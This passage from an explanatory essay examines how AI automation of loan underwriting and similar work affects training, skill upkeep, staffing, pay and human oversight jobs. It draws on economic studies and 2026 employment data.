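| Situation | Novice who just outperforms AI, per month | Fully trained, per month | Ratio | Training | Firm's gain |
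|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 6,000 | – | 5 years | 132,000 |
| AI does the simple work | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1.5 | 2 years | 97,000 |
| AI does most of the work | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | 55,000 |
| AI also doubles experts' output | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 5 years | 265,000 |

If hiring a trainee and correcting their mistakes costs 100,000, the firm would stop training in the second and third situations. The model's main prediction is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a trained person produces more than e times as much as a novice who just outperforms the AI. Below that ratio, training may be less profitable than before. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this "a race" between the two effects.

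A shorter apprenticeship can be good for the trainee, because in this model the firm teaches more slowly than it could. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that an expert can hand over knowledge at any speed, since people learn to judge cases by judging them. Automation takes away the practice as well as the payment, and a firm can't fit five years of cases into two if the system is deciding them.

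Training can also get worse even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models juniors who acquire the skill of whichever expert they work with. If the best experts replace some of their juniors with software, those juniors move to weaker experts, learn less and later teach less. The opposite happens if software lets the best experts take on more juniors. Ide notes that there is little direct evidence yet on which is happening.

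Somebody else could pay for the training. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants and loans, or trainees who agree to work for lower pay after they qualify. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano's account for general readers, suggests that competing firms share the cost. It cites a Singapore scheme that refunds up to 90% of wages during certified training. None of these arrangements provides files for trainees to practise on, so the lender has to find those itself.

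### Ways to practise

Airlines schedule time for pilots to fly by hand. When Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the accident report listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. Industry guidance now recommends that pilots fly by hand regularly. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons also practise regularly without AI and take periodic tests without it. Casner's results suggest that practice has to include the thinking as well as the manual work. An underwriter who can see the score while deciding a file gets less practice at judging it, just as a pilot who flies by hand with the map on gets less practice at navigating.

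*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes giving beginners some of the work that AI can't do and letting them do it unaided, even though the quality will be lower. Suppose a recruit at the lender decides 50 referrals a month and gets 10% wrong, while an experienced underwriter would get 4% wrong. The recruit would make three more wrong decisions a month, and the lender could limit the harm by assigning the recruit referrals for small loans.

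Simulators suit situations that are too rare or too dangerous to practise in real work. *The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response* also stresses the discussion afterwards, when trainees explain how they approached the problem. The lender's simulator could be a folder of old files, some with planted faults such as a misread payslip. A recruit could decide 20 in a day and learn at once which borrowers repaid, instead of waiting two years as recruits used to. *The Capability Transfer* compares this with the training of historians, who study decisions that other people made long ago and have to set aside what they know about the outcome. As usual, the files can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

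Practice at deciding does little to build the second kind of knowledge, knowing where the system goes wrong. Underwriters could learn that by spending a week each quarter with the analysts, building test files and reading the override log. For five underwriters, this would take 100 working days a year and cost 30,000. The argument for this rotation relies more on common sense than on trials.

No study gives a figure for how much practice maintains a skill. Pilots kept their hand-flying skills with little practice, but the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did nearly half their work unaided. There are better figures for learning a skill. Research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees improved after about 140 supervised colonoscopies, and estimated that adequate detection took 325 in men and 539 in women. A lender should therefore expect a recruit to need practice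 on hundreds of files, and should test experienced staff to decide how much practice they need.

### The audit as practice

The lender's monthly audit already gives underwriters suitable practice, because they decide 600 applications without seeing the system's decisions. Split equally, that is 120 applications each, or six days' work. The sample is random, so it includes the plainly good and plainly bad applications that the system never refers to them. In an average month, each underwriter would see about 73 applications that the system approved and 47 that it refused, and the system would have been wrong about two or three of the 120.

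To learn from these files, underwriters need to find out how they did. If an underwriter gets 4% of files wrong and the system gets 2% wrong, the underwriter and the system will disagree on about seven of the 120. A second underwriter has to settle those anyway, and the two underwriters could spend half an hour going through them. Colleagues may make the same mistakes, so the lender should also tell underwriters two years later which of the approved borrowers defaulted.

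The audit also tests the underwriters far better than the 20 old files a quarter suggested earlier. An underwriter whose error rate had doubled from 4% to 8% would still get all 20 right about one time in five. Over a quarter's 360 audit files, the same underwriter would make about 29 mistakes instead of 14, which managers would probably notice.

As a separate exercise, a recruit can decide some of the same files without risk to applicants. At 120 a month, the recruit would pass 500 files in the fifth month. Discussing each file with the recruit for ten minutes would take an experienced underwriter two and a half days a month. These exercises replace the easy cases that beginners used to learn on, though they don't pay for themselves as those cases did.

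One weakness is that people may take less care over a file when nothing depends on it. The lender can reduce this by acting on the results, so that an underwriter who finds a wrong refusal knows the applicant will get a new decision.

### Skills that can lapse

Some skills aren't worth this effort, such as adding up an applicant's debts by hand, as underwriters once did. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people should often delegate to a system that frees much of their judgement for harder questions, and that they may gain humanistic skills as they lose technical ones. It also acknowledges that there is no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same narrow skill until they lose it.

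A practical test is to ask whether anyone would need the skill if the system stopped or made a mistake.

| Skill | Needed if the system stopped? | Needed if it erred? | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up debts by hand | No, a spreadsheet can do it | No | Let it lapse |
| Deciding a whole application from the documents | Yes | Yes | Practise every month |
| Knowing which documents the software misreads | No | Yes | Rotate underwriters through testing |
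| Picking out urgent cases from a long queue | Yes | No | Hold a drill once a year |

Practice also has to be worth its cost. Suppose the system stops for five days, as it does once a year, and the underwriters are out of practice. They each decide 15 applications a day instead of 20, so 125 more applicants wait, at a cost of 22 each. If their error rate also doubles to 8%, they make 15 more wrong decisions, at 600 each. The total is less than 12,000 a year, but the audit that keeps them in practice takes 108,000 worth of their time. The lender could not justify that much practice for the stops alone.

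Mistakes matter more, because they happen every month. In the earlier example, a second model flagged 144 wrong decisions and the underwriters corrected 60% of them. If lack of practice reduced that to 40%, they would correct 29 fewer a month. At 600 per mistake, that would cost about 17,000. The audit costs 9,000 a month, so it would be worth doing for the practice alone if it prevented most of that decline. None of the studies shows whether it would.

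It is also risky to let a skill lapse on the assumption that people will always have the system to help them. With AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that gap could be due to chance. But if it is real, the software did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost.

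## How jobs, staffing and pay change

The example lender's five underwriters have 100 working days a month between them. The audit that keeps them in practice takes 30 of those days, referrals take 50 at the old pace, and testing the system and changing its rules take 20. Five people are therefore enough where the lender once needed 25.

This count includes no time for reviews that applicants request, or for referrals that take longer than ordinary files once did. It also leaves out the new staff who look after the system. An underwriter costs 6,000 a month, so employing 20 fewer saves the lender 120,000 a month. If the lender also hires four analysts and a validator at 8,000 each, ten people replace 25 and the monthly saving falls to 80,000, before software costs.

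### What decides the number of people

Suppose the lender receives *N* applications a month, refers a share *q* of them, and has someone spend *m* minutes checking each automated decision. An underwriter decides 20 referrals a day and works 20 eight-hour days a month. Audits and testing take 50 days whatever the volume. The lender then needs

[*N* × *q* / 20 + *N* × (1 − *q*) × *m* / 480 + 50] / 20

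underwriters.

| Situation | Days on referrals | Days on checks | Days on audits and testing | Underwriters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Referral rate doubles to 20% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Volume triples | 150 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Five-minute check of every automated decision | 50 | 94 | 50 | 9.7 |
| Volume triples, with the five-minute check | 150 | 281 | 50 | 24 |
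| Full 24-minute review of every automated decision | 50 | 450 | 50 | 27.5 |

Tripling the volume only doubles the staff, because the audit sample doesn't need to grow with the number of decisions. A duty to check every decision has a much larger effect. Checking 9,000 decisions for five minutes each adds 750 hours of work a month, or nearly five people, and that work grows with every new application. If underwriters had to review each decision as thoroughly as when they made the decisions themselves, the lender would need more underwriters than it did before it automated.

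The law can therefore affect employment more than the quality of the software does. But where the law lets a lender choose between full reviews and a cheaper safeguard, as in the United Kingdom, the lender will probably choose the cheaper one.

Growth could in principle bring the old jobs back. Without the checks, the lender would need 25 underwriters again if it received 90,000 applications a month, nine times as many as now. Lower prices are unlikely to attract that many people. The lender saves 12 per application on underwriters' pay, so its loans would be only slightly cheaper even if it passed on the whole saving. Quicker decisions might attract more applicants, but many would come from rival lenders, whose underwriters would then have less to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes the same problem with evidence on industrial robots. Firms that bought robots have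 on average added jobs, but firms without them may have lost business, so this doesn't show that robots add jobs overall.

### Traders and insurance agents

Algorithms now place most of the orders in several financial markets, while people develop, test, refine and monitor the algorithms. According to an essay in the magazine Limn, American securities markets averaged about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000, and by autumn 2012 they reached about 5 million a second at peak times. Nobody can review orders at that speed, so a firm's staffing probably depends more on how many strategies and systems it runs than on how many orders it sends.

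Trading jobs now require different skills too. A trader on an exchange floor had to read other people's behaviour and make deals quickly. People who run machine-learned strategies, such as the staff at Tyler Capital, design learning systems and clean data. They also have to cope when the machines fail. Limn describes a former technology chief at a large high-speed trading firm who occasionally switched off its machines to see how the staff managed.

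Risk.net's *Keeping the robots honest* reports a shortage of people to monitor algorithmic trading. A Citi risk manager quoted in the article said there was "no script" for managing the risks of this trading, and that some banks had brought in the teams that check their models. Displaced traders may not have found good jobs despite the shortage, since a floor trader who can't program may not qualify. The Limn essay does not count how many became monitors.

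Insurance is at an earlier stage. Armstrong and Shah describe an insurer of valuable assets, which they call Epsilon. Its field agents inspect property and estimate its risks. They often have technical backgrounds and train extensively to follow long manuals and guidelines. Epsilon wants generative AI to find the relevant guidance, answer the agents' questions and help with their paperwork. Agents would then spend less time searching documents and more time checking whether the software's summary was accurate and suited the property.

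This could make the job either more or less skilled. If the software mainly takes over the paperwork, agents will spend more of their day on the judgements that require training. If it also supplies the knowledge in the manuals, Epsilon may be able to hire people with less training. The company said it wanted help with both, so the effect on its hiring is hard to predict.

### Good and bad supervisory jobs

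Armstrong and Shah led a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of how large companies used generative AI from 2023 to 2025. The researchers interviewed people at more than 20 companies, mainly in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and held events for more than 50 organisations. In all these industries they saw workers move from carrying out tasks to supervisory control, which means watching and directing an automated process. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, for example, software drafted replies to patients' messages and doctors edited them. Some customer service staff had begun to oversee customers' chatbot conversations instead of talking to the customers themselves.

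Jobs of this kind already vary widely in quality and pay. Operators of complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace have well-paid, interesting work, though it can be intense. People who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. The report gives no wage figures for either group. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with generative AI, from tedious review of its output to skilled work interpreting information and solving problems.

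The effect on jobs depends partly on why a firm bought the software. Some tools take over frequent, nearly routine tasks that keep experts from harder work. People who review their output need enough experience to spot mistakes quickly, as a doctor does when checking an automatically written note of a patient's visit. Other tools help beginners handle unfamiliar problems, and these seem to benefit the least skilled most. A third kind predicts what colleagues in other departments would say, which saves everyone time, but one financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less as they used more AI.

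The researchers did not see significant layoffs linked to generative AI. Some people in software engineering said they could produce a week's work in a fraction of the time, which might mean that firms need fewer engineers. Other firms planned to spend the time saved on backlogged projects. The lender also needs enough work to fill the time saved, but it has to wait for people to apply for loans, while a software team may have a long list of unfinished projects.

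The study is better evidence of how tasks are changing than of what happens to jobs. Many of the interviewees were managers, who may describe a change more favourably than the people whose work it affects. Most of the firms were large and long established, and such firms take time to reorganise. Armstrong and Shah point out that new competitors could organise the work quite differently, and jobs would then be lost at the older firms that lost business to them. Google was one of the study's two main funders.

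### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

Oversight can also be unpleasant when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a German university's statistics course, where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

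The tutors could manage the workload and had enough freedom in how they did the task. But they found it repetitive, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. They also felt cut off from the students, because the transcripts they were given had the names removed and most tutors saw helping students as the point of tutoring. They brought the task up less in meetings as the term went on.

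In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software to let tutors choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

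| Complaint | What helped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Choosing which conversations to read | Tutors still found the task repetitive |
| Unclear impact | Messaging students about specific problems | Tutors still didn't know whether their feedback mattered |
| Isolation | Sharing conversations with other tutors | All but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so |

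The last result is odd because tutors said in the workshop that sharing had created a sense of community. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much was missing. They conclude that a better interface can't make people feel they have an impact if their corrections don't reach the system or the people it affects.

Only eight tutors answered the questionnaire, too few to support statistical conclusions, and the researchers don't claim that the findings apply generally. The tutors also had other duties that involved contact with students, so someone who only reviewed transcripts might find the work worse. But a professional underwriter may have more reason than a student tutor to care about the result.

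*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

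Someone doing the lender's five-minute checks would review 96 files a day and find about two wrong decisions, if they missed none. The work would be better if underwriters shared these checks, alongside referrals and testing, than if the lender hired people only to check files. The lender could also tell underwriters what happened after an override, such as whether the borrower repaid or the analysts changed a rule. This would take little effort, and the tutors' complaints suggest that it would matter to underwriters.

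### Expert and inexpert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) offer an explanation of why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others. They define expertise as the ability to perform a particular task. Expertise earns higher pay because some people lack it and so can't do the job. Most jobs combine expert tasks with simpler ones, and each worker has to do both.

If software takes over the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining tasks require more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks lowers pay and raises employment, because more people qualify.

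Computers automated routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still handled problems that require training, while inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding work, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
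|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, and their number almost tripled. In an article from MIT Sloan, Thompson explains that taxi drivers once relied on knowing the local streets well, and that satellite navigation led to lower wages and many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to become a driver, so navigation may explain only part of that change.

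To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. Software matched descriptions with similar meanings to show which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. The researchers used the words in each description to estimate how much expertise the task required, because rare words specific to a field tend to signal specialised work. In occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. Losing expert tasks or gaining simple ones had the opposite effects.

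Occupations tended to grow when they gained tasks and shrink when they lost them, regardless of how the expertise they required changed. An occupation can therefore require more skill and still provide fewer jobs.

Competition for jobs could hold down the pay of the lender's five underwriters for years, even though their remaining work is harder. The system now handles the clearly good and clearly bad applications, leaving the underwriters the doubtful ones, along with audits and tests. The theory seems to imply that their pay should rise, but the lender employs fewer underwriters because it has less work for them, not because few people qualify. Twenty experienced underwriters are now looking for jobs, and more will be if other lenders automate.

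Autor and Thompson mention a similar difficulty. Employment of accounting clerks might have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers needed only so much accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming elastic demand, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of an occupation's work increases the amount people buy by more than 1%, but they acknowledge that the explanation is plausible. It probably matters more in some jobs than others, and it looks strong for the lender, whose loans would become only slightly cheaper.

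Another objection is that the theory assumes each worker does every task in an occupation, whereas firms can divide the tasks among different workers. The lender could keep its underwriters for referrals and hire less qualified people for the five-minute checks. At 6,000 a month each, the extra 4.7 people would cost about 28,000 a month. If the lender reduced each check to comparing a payslip with a number on the screen, it might fill those jobs for 3,500 a month each and pay about 16,000 in total. Almost anyone could do such a simple check, so the jobs would be poorly paid and the checks would protect few applicants. The legal requirements for competence and authority limit how far a lender can simplify the work in this way.

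### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the main limit on what an economy can do with AI. The cost of automating a task falls as computers improve, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. So the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check grows. Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to these two costs.

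| Zone | Automation | Checking | Possible example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Reading the income on a payslip |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Refusing applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid |
| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | Questioning an employer on a call that a colleague can listen to |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Judging whether an applicant's plan to change careers is realistic |

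If the lender's five underwriters did nothing but five-minute checks, they could check 9,600 decisions a month. If the system made 90,000, they would check 11% of them, and faster software would lower that share. Catalini and colleagues argue that the unchecked work may look productive while failing to do what people wanted.

They predict that pay will fall for any work whose results are easy to measure, however much training it once required. They expect the rewards to go to people who can check what AI produces and to those willing to take responsibility for it. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini predicts that companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit". A lender might, for instance, pay more for a credit model if the supplier agreed to cover losses from the model's errors.

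Their account also explains why experts might be reluctant to share what they know. They call this the "codifier's curse": specialists who record their knowledge provide the material to automate their own jobs. At the lender, underwriters write down their reasons for overrides, and analysts turn the best ones into rules. A rule that settles 100 referrals a month saves five working days, or a quarter of one underwriter's time. Underwriters who realize this may keep their best reasons to themselves, unless managers promise that the time saved will go to other work.

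The paper is a theory, and its central assumption is open to question because checking doesn't always require someone to look at each result. An audit of 600 randomly chosen decisions measures the error rate about as well for 90,000 decisions as for 9,000, though it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. Software can also do some of the checking, such as testing whether a program gives the right output. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. That danger is real, but in the earlier example, a second model that shared half of the first one's errors still caught 72 of 180 errors.

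Even if few people can check automated decisions, those who can won't necessarily earn more, because their pay also depends on who is harmed by mistakes. An employer pays well only if it wants the work done, and the paper argues that firms may profit from skipping checks while other people bear the risk. A wrong refusal costs the lender at most 300 in lost profit and usually goes unnoticed, so without a law or a lawsuit, the lender has little reason to pay somebody to find such errors.

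The two theories also give different impressions of the five-minute check. Checking may be scarce in the economy as a whole, as Catalini and colleagues argue, but almost anyone can sit in front of the lender's screen, while people who can recognise a wrong decision are hard to find. If the lender designs the job so that people can use that ability, Autor and Thompson's theory also suggests higher pay.

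### Employment figures from 2026

The clearest sign of change in American employment is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and grouped occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

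Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the data showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young people arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Base pay had changed little.

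Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Exposed occupations had also followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs.

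Reduced hiring is to be expected early in such a change, because it lets a firm shrink without dismissing anyone, but it is slow. If 15% of the lender's original 25 underwriters left each year and it replaced none of them, it would take about ten years to get down to five. The lender would take on no beginners during that time, which would add to the shortage of training described earlier. Armstrong and Shah also heard of slower hiring of junior software engineers, but couldn't tell whether firms were responding to what AI had done or to what they expected it to do.

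French evidence is less definite. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because firms have made only modest use of AI and too little time has passed.

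Customer service was quick to adopt generative AI, but Armstrong and Shah report only a small change in employment there. American advertisements for customer service jobs did fall, but the decline began a year before ChatGPT appeared.

AI could move some call centre jobs abroad instead of ending them. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that firms can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The article compares this with an early AI translation feature on eBay that increased international exports by 17.5%.

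Measures of exposure have misled people before. Armstrong and Shah cite a 2013 forecast that 47% of American employment was vulnerable to automation, and a later study that changed the method slightly and got 9%. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but the number of radiologists has since grown.

None of these employment figures isolates oversight work, because they count people by occupation, not by task. Payroll records would still list the lender's five remaining underwriters as underwriters, although they spend half their time on audits and testing, and would list the four analysts and the validator under other titles. The records would show 20 fewer underwriters and five new technical staff, but would not include the hours anyone spent checking the system. Measuring those hours would require surveying people about how they divide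 their working day, and repeating the survey as their employers automate.
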